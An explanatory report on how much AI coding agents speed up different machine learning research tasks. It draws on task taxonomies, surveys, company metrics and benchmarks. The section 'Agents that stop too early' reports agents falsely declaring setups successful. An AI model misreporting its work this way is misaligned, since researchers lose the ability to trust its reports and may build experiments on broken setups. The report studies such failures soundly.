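# Which Machine Learning Research Tasks AI Speeds Up Most and Least

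## What are the tasks, and what counts as speeding one up?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers in the field build models, look for better ways to train them and study how they behave. Many now hand parts of this work to AI, chiefly to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run commands and respond to the results over many steps. How much this helps varies greatly by task. An agent may write a data-loading script in a few minutes but be little help in deciding whether to continue the project for another month. Comparing tasks requires a list of them and a definition of "faster", and at least four definitions are in use.

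### A small project, from idea to paper

In a hypothetical project, a researcher suspects that a small language model would learn arithmetic better if its training examples ran from easy to hard. She reads what others have published on the ordering of training data and decides that the question is worth two weeks. Then she plans an experiment in which one model gets the examples in order, another gets them shuffled, and everything else stays the same.

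Next she needs code and data. Training a model means showing it examples and adjusting the numbers inside it, its parameters, so that a measure of its error, the loss, falls. One execution of that process is a training run, and it can last from minutes to months. She collects arithmetic problems, removes duplicates and writes glue code, which connects existing libraries, data formats and systems without adding a new method. She also writes an evaluation, a program that gives the trained model problems it has not seen and scores the answers. (A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which many groups use to compare AI systems, is a benchmark.)

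Her training code may be slow. Models run on GPUs, chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, has its own low-level program, called a kernel. A badly written kernel leaves much of an expensive chip idle. Most researchers use kernels that specialists wrote, but a new method sometimes needs a new one.

A researcher does short test runs before the long ones. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* distinguish a smoke run, which checks only that the pipeline is connected, from a canary run, which uses the real data and configuration under strict limits to check, for example, that the loss goes down. The researcher then launches the real runs and monitors them, which at large scale is a job in itself. The team that trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, spent large parts of the day looking at loss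 curves, pausing unstable runs, restarting from saved checkpoints and replacing unhealthy machines.

Suppose one of her runs crashes overnight. She reads the log, fixes the bug and restarts. Once the runs finish, the model with ordered examples scores two points higher. To find out whether that difference means anything, she repeats the runs with different random starting values and looks for test problems that leaked into the training data. Then she writes the paper. At several points she has relied on research taste, the judgement about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing or trusting.

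### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks using O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations in the United States. O\*NET is too coarse for this purpose. Its closest match to the researcher above is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed for that occupation, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe nearly everything she did.

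In June 2026 Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, published a more detailed list, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. It divides the work of a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models, into six phases and more than sixty tasks.

| Phase | What it covers | In the small project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Giving the question two weeks |
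| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Ordered against shuffled examples, all else equal |
| Build | Code and datasets | Cleaning problems, training and scoring code, perhaps a kernel |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Test runs, the launch, the overnight crash |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Repeat runs, the search for leaks, reading papers |
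| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | The paper |

Each phase has subcategories. "Run", for instance, contains monitoring runs, keeping hardware clusters healthy, and keeping the systems that serve users stable. The authors split a task whenever its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times, and they used narrower categories for tasks that involve taste, because people disagree about how well AI handles it. They considered sorting tasks by stage of model development (pre-training, post-training, inference) instead, but decided against it, partly because "writing code for experiments" would have appeared under several stages.

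They also rated every task by how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1, marginal | Handy now and then for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text; the work itself does not change |
| 2, assists | Meaningful speed-ups on parts of the task; a human mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a human makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
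| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a human supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement |

The ratings are the authors' own judgement, which they call quite subjective, and they describe the whole list as a first attempt. Epoch AI published the piece in a newsletter whose posts represent only their authors' views. A list of what humans do may also become outdated. The authors give the example that AI systems might never need to write memos summarising key findings if they can inform one another in some other way.

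The scale records who does the work but not how long it takes. Moving a ten-minute chore from 2 to 5 saves less than ten minutes, while a modest improvement in a task that fills half the week could save a day. Converting ratings into time saved requires knowing how researchers divide their hours among the tasks, and published figures on that are scarce. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed that companies track this with automatic time-tracking software, but listed the software as still to be developed. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, asked about it in a survey of technical workers in early 2026 but did not have the capacity to analyse those answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, sorts the output of the company's coding agents into Epoch's six phases. It measures that output in tokens, the fragments of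 text that a model writes, so the breakdown doesn't show how researchers spend their time. OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), does address how researchers allocate their time, but only for one company. An average speedup for the whole field, weighted by hours, would therefore be largely guesswork.

### Four measures that pass for one another

Speedup, strictly defined, is the human time a task takes without AI divided by the human time it takes with AI. The cleanest way to measure it is to randomly assign tasks to people with and without AI, but this has become hard to do. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why METR no longer trusts data from its second such trial. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and these are probably the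 developers AI helps most. Developers who run several agents at once also struggle to say how long each task took.

METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned them to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a ratio of 1.8. This ratio compares the two models and doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. It also comes from a pilot with a single task.

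The unaided success rate is the share of delegated tasks that an agent completes without human intervention. It does not measure speedup, because an agent that fails half the time can still save hours if its failures are obvious. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (serving finished models). Success rates also depend on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. In the first of its two reports, OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention.

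Volume of output is the easiest thing to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not amount to eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He calculates that if a line of code is still worth what it was before 2025, standard economic models all show coding agents more than doubling a researcher's effective output. This estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

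Employers and research fields care about the value of output, and gains in value can differ from time saved because people change what they do once some tasks become faster. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer with an eight-hour day. Before AI, a document and a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) each take an hour, and the engineer does four of each. AI then halves the time for pull requests, and the engineer switches to four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would now take six hours, so the speedup on old tasks is 8/6, or 1.33. The new day's work would once have taken twelve hours, so the speedup on new tasks is 12/8, or 1.5. The gain in value lies between the two, provided the engineer divides the day sensibly and knows how much AI helps with each task. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by a factor of about 1.41.

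The three numbers differ more when the speedup is larger. If a pull request takes five hours before AI and one hour after, the gains are 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because AI has made it quick.

Such tasks are common enough to distort measurements. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 coding-agent transcripts from seven of its own technical staff and estimated that the work would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without AI. It treated those factors as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity. One reason was that 27% of the work done with Claude would not have happened otherwise, according to an internal survey at Anthropic. Another was that nobody uses an agent all day. By METR's arithmetic, four hours of coding sped up by a factor of 4 and four hours of meetings give an overall speedup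 of 2.5. This is the new-task figure, because it assumes an even split of the day with AI. Someone who split an eight-hour day evenly before AI would now need five hours for the same work, a speedup of 1.6.

### What people report about themselves

Much of the evidence on individual tasks comes from researchers' own estimates, so it matters how reliable those estimates are. In one of the most detailed surveys, run from February to April 2026, METR questioned 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked separately about speed, meaning the difference AI makes to how long tasks take, and value, meaning whatever the respondent, the team or its leadership would find valuable. For value, METR asked, among other things, how many months it would have taken to deliver last month's worth of value without AI, and how many copies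 of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement.

The median reported speed gain was 3x, while the medians for the three questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected speed gains to exceed value gains and was surprised that the gap was not larger. A researcher might spend a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. That is a speed gain of 3.9x for the week (0.9 + 30 × 0.1), even if nobody needed the website.

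Both sets of answers may be too high. In METR's trial of early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced developers down by about 20%, but the developers believed they had become faster, overestimating the effect of AI on their time by some 40 percentage points. The tools were much weaker then, so the size of the error may be different in 2026. The respondents may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who finish a long survey about AI may hold unusual views on it. METR's own employees, who know the 2025 result well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans weakly towards the view that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, though they may also have overcorrected or do different work. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public output from two of them,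 and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

The gap between speed and value is probably sturdier than either number, because the same people gave both answers.

### Expected human time

Success rates and speedups can be joined with a little algebra. Suppose a researcher hands a task to an agent. She spends *b* minutes on the briefing and *c* minutes checking what comes back; *c* is the checking cost. With probability *p* the output is usable and she is done. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *p*, she does the task again herself, which takes *r* minutes. Averaged over many such tasks, her time is

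E = b + c + (1 − p)r

and the speedup is H/E, where *H* is the time the task takes her without AI. The agent's own running time does not appear, on the assumption that she does something else meanwhile.

Suppose the task takes three hours by hand and a failure leaves nothing worth keeping, so H = r = 180 minutes. Suppose also that the briefing takes 10 minutes and the check 20. These times are invented, but for *p* we can use OpenAI's two success rates. At p = 0.79, E is 10 + 20 + 0.21 × 180 = 67.8 minutes and the speedup is about 2.7. At p = 0.25, E is 10 + 20 + 0.75 × 180 = 165 minutes and the speedup is about 1.1, which saves the researcher 15 minutes on average. Below p = 1/6 she would lose time, since briefing and checking would take longer than the successes save.

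Even with a perfect agent, her speedup could not exceed 180/30, or 6, because she would still spend 30 minutes on briefing and checking. Slow checking can also cancel much of the benefit of a high success rate. If the check takes 90 minutes instead of 20, the speedup at p = 0.79 drops from 2.7 to 1.3.

The redo time, r, varies more than the example assumes. It may be shorter than H if part of the failed attempt is usable, or longer if the researcher has to fix problems the attempt created. Often the researcher sends the agent back to try again. If every new attempt had the same independent chance of success, E would shrink to (b + c)/p, or 38 minutes at p = 0.79 and 120 at p = 0.25. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that misunderstood a task once is likely to misunderstand it again. Researchers do routinely go back to the AI. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and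 Chatterji (2026) studied messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When carrying out research, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request required greater expertise.

So far the check has caught every failure. Some mistakes in machine learning are silent errors, which let the code run and produce plausible numbers that are wrong. Let *m* be the probability that a faulty output passes the check, and *d* the extra time lost before somebody notices, on top of the redo. Then

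E = b + c + (1 − p)r + md

Suppose one output in twenty has an error that checking misses, and each such error wastes 20 hours of follow-up experiments based on it. The new term then adds an average of 0.05 × 1,200 = 60 minutes per task, and the speedup at p = 0.79 falls from 2.7 to 1.4. People also make mistakes they don't notice, so a fair comparison would add a similar term to H. If nobody ever finds the error, d is zero and the calculated speedup doesn't fall, even though the work is worth less.

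## What do comparisons across tasks show?

To use the formula for expected time, a researcher needs agents' success rate on each kind of task. Success rates from separate studies are hard to compare because each study chooses its own tasks and definition of success, but a few sources apply one method to several kinds of research work. Most are AI companies, which can see what their own researchers ask agents to do.

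### Success by type and length of task

OpenAI made the most direct comparison in its November 2026 report. The unaided success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code come from there, and cover August 1 to October 18, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI also grouped tasks by the time a person would probably need for them:

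| Estimated human time | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did worse on longer tasks in both months, but length mattered less in October. Doubling the length of a task halved the odds of success (successes divided by failures) in March and cut them by 37% in October. If the October pattern continued for one more doubling, agents would finish about 25% of tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours.

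The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those in companies' internal data. The time horizon, which METR popularized, is the length of task (in human time) that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 177 times that in Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the tasks in the two-to-four-hour band, but reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

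Naam's ratios shrink to 33 and 41 when he compares the companies' data with estimates for matching models instead of the best ones. The gap is still large, and he attributes it to how people build benchmarks. They need tasks that a program can grade as right or wrong, and this leaves out much of the messiness of real work. Some of the gap may also come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses. A researcher can easily ask an agent to fix a bug that turns out to be a hardware fault, whereas benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks.

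Task length could account for much of the difference in success rates between monitoring and work on serving code, if monitoring requests are mostly quick looks at a loss curve and coding requests are mostly large. A success rate of 79% is about what OpenAI's agents achieve on an average 12-minute task, and 25% is what the October pattern predicts for a task longer than a working day. The coding tasks would have to be some fifty times as long, though. The type of work probably matters too, but estimating how much would require success rates for monitoring and coding tasks of the same length.

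### A higher success rate can save less time

If a failed attempt leaves nothing usable, the researcher has to do the whole task by hand, and *r* equals *H*. The average time saved per delegated task is then

H − E = pH − (b + c)

If a typical task takes 3 hours in the shorter band and 6 hours in the longer one, and briefing and checking take the 30 minutes invented earlier, the average savings can be calculated from October's success rates. Delegating a three-hour task saves 0.46 × 180 − 30 = 53 minutes, and delegating a six-hour task saves 0.35 × 360 − 30 = 96 minutes. The longer task saves more even though the agent fails at it more often. Longer tasks may also take longer to brief and check, but even if that took 60 minutes, delegating the six-hour task would save 66 minutes, which is still more than 53.

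The same calculation with March's success rates gives 11 and 17 minutes. By October, the success rate on the shorter tasks had doubled, but the time saved had risen almost fivefold, because time spent on briefing and checking had offset most of the benefit in March.

Monitoring has the opposite problem. An agent that does 79% of a 12-minute check saves about nine minutes of work, less than the 30 minutes it would take to brief the agent and check its work. The tradeoff is much better if one briefing covers a whole night of checks. A monitoring agent's value therefore depends at least as much on how many checks it can do per briefing as on its success rate.

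These sums probably understate the benefit, since they count a task that the agent finishes after a short correction as a total loss.

### How a classifier judged the outcomes

There were too many sessions to read by hand, so in its September report OpenAI described using an "agentic classifier" to judge whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked of them. This is an AI system that sorts items into categories and works over several steps, as a coding agent does. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and its charts of success over time also omit any point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 different users. OpenAI updated the method for its November figures, so the two sets should not be plotted as one trend.

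Excluding uncertain outcomes could affect success rates a lot. Suppose the classifier could not determine the outcome of a fifth of the tasks in some group, and 46% of the rest succeeded. The group's true success rate could then be anywhere from 37%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 57%, if they all succeeded. The excluded tasks are also unlikely to be a random sample. A crashed training run is easy to detect, but advice on experimental design may prove good or bad only months later, or never. Comparisons between types of task could therefore be less accurate than comparisons within one type.

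Silent errors also complicate these comparisons, because faulty work that a researcher accepts looks like a success in the available evidence. This would inflate success rates most for tasks where mistakes are hard to see.

### Why the rise since March is hard to interpret

The increase from 23% to 46% may partly reflect a change in what researchers delegate, a caution that EconoTimes attributes to OpenAI itself. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) likewise notes that better models and better choices about what to hand over could both have raised the rate.

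A change in the mix of tasks can greatly change the overall success rate even if the agents don't improve at any task. For example, a company's agents might do only two kinds of work, monitoring runs with 79% success and writing serving code with 25% success. If monitoring makes up 10% of the delegated tasks, the overall success rate is 0.1 × 79 + 0.9 × 25, or about 30%. If monitoring grows to 40% of the tasks, the overall rate rises to about 47%. Comparing tasks within OpenAI's length bands reduces this problem because those tasks would take a person similar amounts of time, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty.

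The bias could also run the other way and hide part of the improvement. People tend to give a capable assistant harder problems, which would lower the success rate within a length band. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks as 2026 went on. One way to separate the effects would be to give old and new models the same tasks, as METR did in its pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, but only for one task.

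### Where researchers use agents most

Success rates cover only the tasks researchers choose to delegate. OpenAI's September token counts give some idea of what those tasks are. In January 2026, the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and run monitoring. High-level planning remained a minimal share.

The token count shows what researchers use agents for, but it is weak evidence of how much the agents help them. An agent that tries five wrong fixes before finding the right one produces more tokens than an agent that gets it right immediately. An agent watching a run all night may produce thousands of lines of output, nearly all showing no change. In planning, a single good suggestion to drop a project could save a month but would add very few tokens to the count.

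Spending figures have the same weakness. In mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by October that had risen to $2,400. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said such increases can reflect more activity, but also a switch to more expensive models or changes in how the models and the software around them behave.

Experiments are closer to what researchers want than tokens or lines of code, and their number has grown much more slowly. In September OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but noted that the company's computing power had also grown significantly. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, interprets the charts in the November report as showing that tokens and lines of code rose steeply while experiments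 per researcher nearly levelled off. Limited computing power could explain this. Researchers could also be running larger or better-chosen experiments, in which case the count would understate their progress.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. According to The Rundown AI and EconoTimes, the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, for three months of access. If a team's output is proportional to its size, someone who would accept the headcount trade thinks each remaining person with agents is worth at least 1/0.6, or about 1.7, people without them. That fits the range of 1.4x to 2x that METR found when it asked technical workers about value, but it is far below the elevenfold growth in agent activity, which by October averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. However, the question was hypothetical,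 and a team forced to shrink would presumably not lose its best members first.

None of these figures provides the weights needed to average across tasks. OpenAI tracked its researchers' effort by research area. Contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September, partly because of new hires and internal transfers. Safety researchers write code, monitor runs and draft papers, so these data don't show how much effort went to each task.

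### Troubleshooting and planning

Some evidence that AI helps with technical support doesn't depend on tokens. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. OpenAI reports that attendance declined in 2026 and that one team stopped holding the sessions, which gave it more time to improve its systems. Posts in a main internal support channel also fell, and as far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people.

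This evidence is partly anecdotal, and fewer questions do not prove that the agents' answers are as good as a colleague's. But it does concern time that people no longer spend. It also includes a saving that success rates don't measure, because an agent that solves a researcher's problem saves the infrastructure engineer's time too.

The low use of agents for planning matches what researchers say about the agents. According to The Rundown AI, people OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans'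 advantage in ideas would last.

Researchers expected a divide of this kind before such agents existed. In interviews with Epoch AI for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), they judged engineering tasks easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and predicted that automation would centre on coding in the near term. The amount of code that agents now write supports that prediction. But "engineering" has proved too broad a category for predicting success, since it includes both the monitoring that agents usually get right and the serving code that they usually get wrong.

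### What Anthropic and Google count

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes an index that uses Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale to estimate how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes how the company built it in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude grader assigned the ratings.

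In August, Claude led about 26% of the work (level 4), up from under 1% in February. No measured work was fully autonomous. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level (level 3) or above, so roughly two-thirds was at level 3.

The index weights tasks by human working time, as The Rundown AI points out, so rare tasks count less than daily ones. This improves on a plain list of ratings. But the ratings come from the model whose contribution they measure, and they may be inaccurate. Work that leaves written records is also easier to sample than a conversation in which two researchers abandon an idea, and the unsampled work may be the least automated.

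Anthropic has also sorted Claude's work sessions by how open-ended the task was, and put the success rate on the most open-ended tasks at 76% in May 2026. OpenAI's rates for long tasks are much lower, but the two companies measure success differently. A Claude session can end in success after several human corrections, while OpenAI's November figures count only tasks without any. Open-ended tasks also aren't necessarily long.

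Google's and OpenAI's figures could describe very similar agents, even though they seem to conflict. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, so about 12% did not. Google's figure is a share of all code changes, including those that nobody would have given to an agent alone, while OpenAI's rates are shares of delegated tasks. Suppose a team makes 100 changes, delegates 30 of them entirely to agents and gets 12 back that need no help. The agents have succeeded at 40% of delegated tasks, close to OpenAI's rate for tasks of two to four hours, but 88% of the team's changes have still needed a human.

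| Question | Where the evidence agrees | Where it conflicts or leaves doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Do agents help with monitoring runs? | OpenAI saw use grow; its later estimate of unaided success was 79% | The tasks may be short, and one briefing must cover many checks to save much time |
| Do they help with writing code? | It was the largest use at OpenAI in January, as the researchers in Owen would have expected | Unaided success was only 25% for inference and serving code |
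| Do they help with troubleshooting? | Use rose at OpenAI while requests for human help fell | The evidence is partly anecdotal and from one company |
| Do they help decide what to research? | Little use for planning; interviewees criticised agents' judgement | Codex contributed key insights to GPT-6.2 Astra, and token counts miss short but valuable advice |
| Are longer tasks harder? | Yes, in both months of OpenAI's data | Benchmarks imply far longer horizons than the internal data that Naam analyses |
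| Can agents work without people? | Anthropic found no fully autonomous work; most code changes at Google needed a human | OpenAI's agents finished 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, but the companies count different things |

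## How much does AI help with routine research code?

OpenAI's agents usually get serving code wrong, but coding tasks vary widely in difficulty. Much of the code a researcher writes is routine, meaning that many people have written something similar before and it adds nothing to the idea she is testing.

### Boilerplate, configuration and glue code

The researcher with the arithmetic experiment needs a data loader, which reads problems from a file, turns the text into numbers and feeds them to the model in batches. Almost every machine learning project has a similar one, and programmers call such code boilerplate.

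She also wants a sweep, a set of training runs that differ only in a few settings. She lists the settings in a configuration file:

```
learning_rate: [0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001]
order: [easy_to_hard, shuffled]
seed: [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]
```

A launcher reads the file and starts one run for each combination, 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 in all.

A researcher's old evaluation script sends a model a question as text and reads text back, but her new model takes and returns lists of numbers. She can connect them with glue code, in this case a wrapper of perhaps ten lines that converts between the two formats.

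Language models are trained on many public examples of routine research code, so they have little to invent. They also get fast feedback. If a wrapper returns the wrong kind of object, the script crashes within seconds, and the agent can read the error message and try again. The researcher can check the result quickly too, for example by printing one batch from a data loader and looking at it.

In *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*, Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025) separate coding from problem framing, which includes breaking a problem down and choosing algorithms. They think AI codes well from a clear specification but needs human guidance on framing. They consider it especially good at writing boilerplate for automated tests. Their rules are based on experience, not an experiment. Better measurements exist for a related task, getting someone else's research code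 to run.

### Setting up a research repository

Researchers usually publish their code as a repository, a folder of files with a record of changes. To run it, someone has to build an environment with the right version of Python, the libraries the code depends on and, for most machine learning work, matching GPU software. Repositories rarely list all of this, and libraries keep changing after researchers stop updating their code.

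*SUPER* (2024) was an early test of whether AI could handle routine research code. Its 45 tasks use little-known repositories from language research. In a typical task, an agent had to install the dependencies, load a new dataset, train a small model and report a score that matched a human expert's answer to within 0.01. The best model, GPT-4o, solved 16.3% of the tasks. It solved 46.1% of 152 smaller problems taken from them, such as fixing a single conflict between libraries. Agents were better at fixing a specific error than at exploring unfamiliar files to learn how the code was organized. A year later, *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) reported that a simple agent using GPT-5 scored 41% on the full tasks.

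*EnvBench* (2025) tests only environment setup, but on many more repositories: 329 in Python and 665 in Java and related languages. The best method configured 6.69% of the Python repositories and 29.47% of the others. Scores from 2026 are much higher, but they vary with which repositories are tested and how success is defined. The newer tests come from *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *SetupX* (2026), *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) and *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

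| Test | Repositories | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchEnvBench, March | 44 recent AI projects | The software can see the GPU | 93.2% |
| | | The code computes on one GPU | 48.8% |
| | | The code runs on several GPUs | 37.5% |
| SetupX, May | 100 Python projects from EnvBench's pool | One AI looks for faults and another rules on them | 92% |
| DeployBench, June | 51 projects behind published papers, 25 of them in AI | A short version of the paper's own experiment runs | 51.0% (AI projects: 52.0%) |
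| Pan and colleagues, September | 200 harder Python projects | The environment builds | 81.0% |
| EnvPilot, September | 112 projects in nine languages | An AI judge confirms that the project's tests ran | 75.0% |

The lowest scores come from tests that run real research code. A lenient check can hide most of the problem. When *SetupX* re-examined environments built with EnvBench's method, 90% passed a static analysis of the code, but only 38% could import their libraries. One project in ResearchEnvBench, Meta's Sapiens, needs a library called mmcv. Two agents installed it, and a simple import worked, but the training script also needed a part of mmcv that has to be compiled for the exact GPU software in use. Both agents failed because that part was missing, after each had worked for more than ten minutes and built an environment of over 11 gigabytes.

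Newer models probably do better on the two hardest tests, which used models such as GPT-5.1-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. Repeated attempts also help. Pan and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Opus 5 model three times on each of their 200 projects to count its tests. For every project in the final set, the tests loaded properly in at least one attempt.

Many setup problems recur from one project to the next, which helps explain why agents can solve them. Chen and colleagues extracted 667 fixes from records of earlier attempts. Each fix includes a problem, an explanation and a command. For example, if Rust's build tool crashes because a certain shared library is missing, one short command installs the library. In *SetupX*, access to a similar store of fixes raised the pass rate from 82% to 92%. Replacing the underlying model with Claude Opus 4.6 left the rate at 92%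 and multiplied the cost by more than ten.

### Agents that stop too early

Agents failed 181 times in DeployBench, and in 102 of those cases the agent itself had decided to stop. GPT-5.3-Codex, the best performer, had to set up AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning models efficiently. It installed the method's own library, tested it on a toy model and reported success. The AdaLoRA paper's training script then crashed because another library was missing.

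The published counts give a rough idea of how often a model's report of success is correct. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 26 tasks and wrongly reported success on 12 others when it stopped. If it also reported success on every task it passed, 26 of its 38 reports of success, or 68%, were correct. The same calculation gives 83% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 19% for GPT-5.4-Mini.

A researcher can avoid most of this risk by choosing the check herself. For AdaLoRA, DeployBench's check runs the paper's own script for three steps on 64 training examples, which takes minutes. Suppose a setup would take her three hours by hand, and briefing the agent and running such a check take 15 minutes of her time. If the agent succeeds 51% of the time and she does the setup by hand when it fails, her expected time is 15 + 0.49 × 180 = 103 minutes, a speedup of about 1.7. If she relies on the agent's report instead, she may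 discover a faulty setup only after planning a week of experiments around the repository.

### When the code is the new part

The researcher's own idea is the rule that decides which arithmetic problems are harder and when the model should see them. If the idea is new, no public repository contains code for it. Running the code is also a weaker test of whether it is correct, because a program that puts the problems in the wrong order won't crash.

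ResearchCodeBench tests this kind of programming with 212 tasks in which a model must implement the novel part of a machine learning paper. The best reported model got 37.3% right, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey last updated in July. The survey also reports that 58.6% of errors were semantic, meaning that the code ran but did the wrong thing. If that share applies to the best model's failures, then about 37% of its attempts (0.627 × 0.586) ran but were wrong, so code that ran was about as likely to be wrong as right.

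*SciReplicate-Bench* (2025) has a similar design, with 100 tasks from 36 language-processing papers. A model gets a paper's description of an algorithm and the surrounding repository, and writes one missing function, which is checked with ten test cases. Kong and colleagues report a best score of 39%.

In the same survey, leading systems score more than 76% on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported bugs in established software projects. The gap is consistent with success falling as code departs from familiar patterns. Part of it may also be due to timing, because SciReplicate-Bench dates from April 2025 and models have improved a great deal since. The scores on novel code are therefore better evidence that a gap exists than of what current models can do.

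AI can also struggle with familiar tasks. In early 2025, the best method on the EnvBench benchmark could configure fewer than 7% of Python repositories. Setting up a repository takes many steps, and one missing library is enough to make it fail.

### How much code Claude writes at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. As the share grew, daily merged code per engineer rose eightfold.

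The 80% figure counts only lines merged to production, so it leaves out many of the scripts that researchers run only a few times. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Even for production code, 80% is probably too low. Engineers now merge eight times as much code as they did in 2024, so the remaining 20% would be about 1.6 times everything an engineer merged that year. It seems unlikely that engineers who mostly direct and review Claude write more code by hand than they did then. Anthropic says the remainder includes automatically generated code, and that its method misses some of Claude's work.

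The eightfold increase measures the quantity of code, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Neither figure separates routine code from other work. Counting lines also gives a file of boilerplate, which adds hundreds of lines, more weight than a correction to the training method, which may add three.

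### Plots, dashboards and tools nobody would have built

Standard plots of results are among the easiest research products to hand over to AI. Kong and colleagues say this is because a plotting script starts from structured data and researchers can run it to check it. Diagrams that explain a method are harder because the arrows and labels have to match what the method does.

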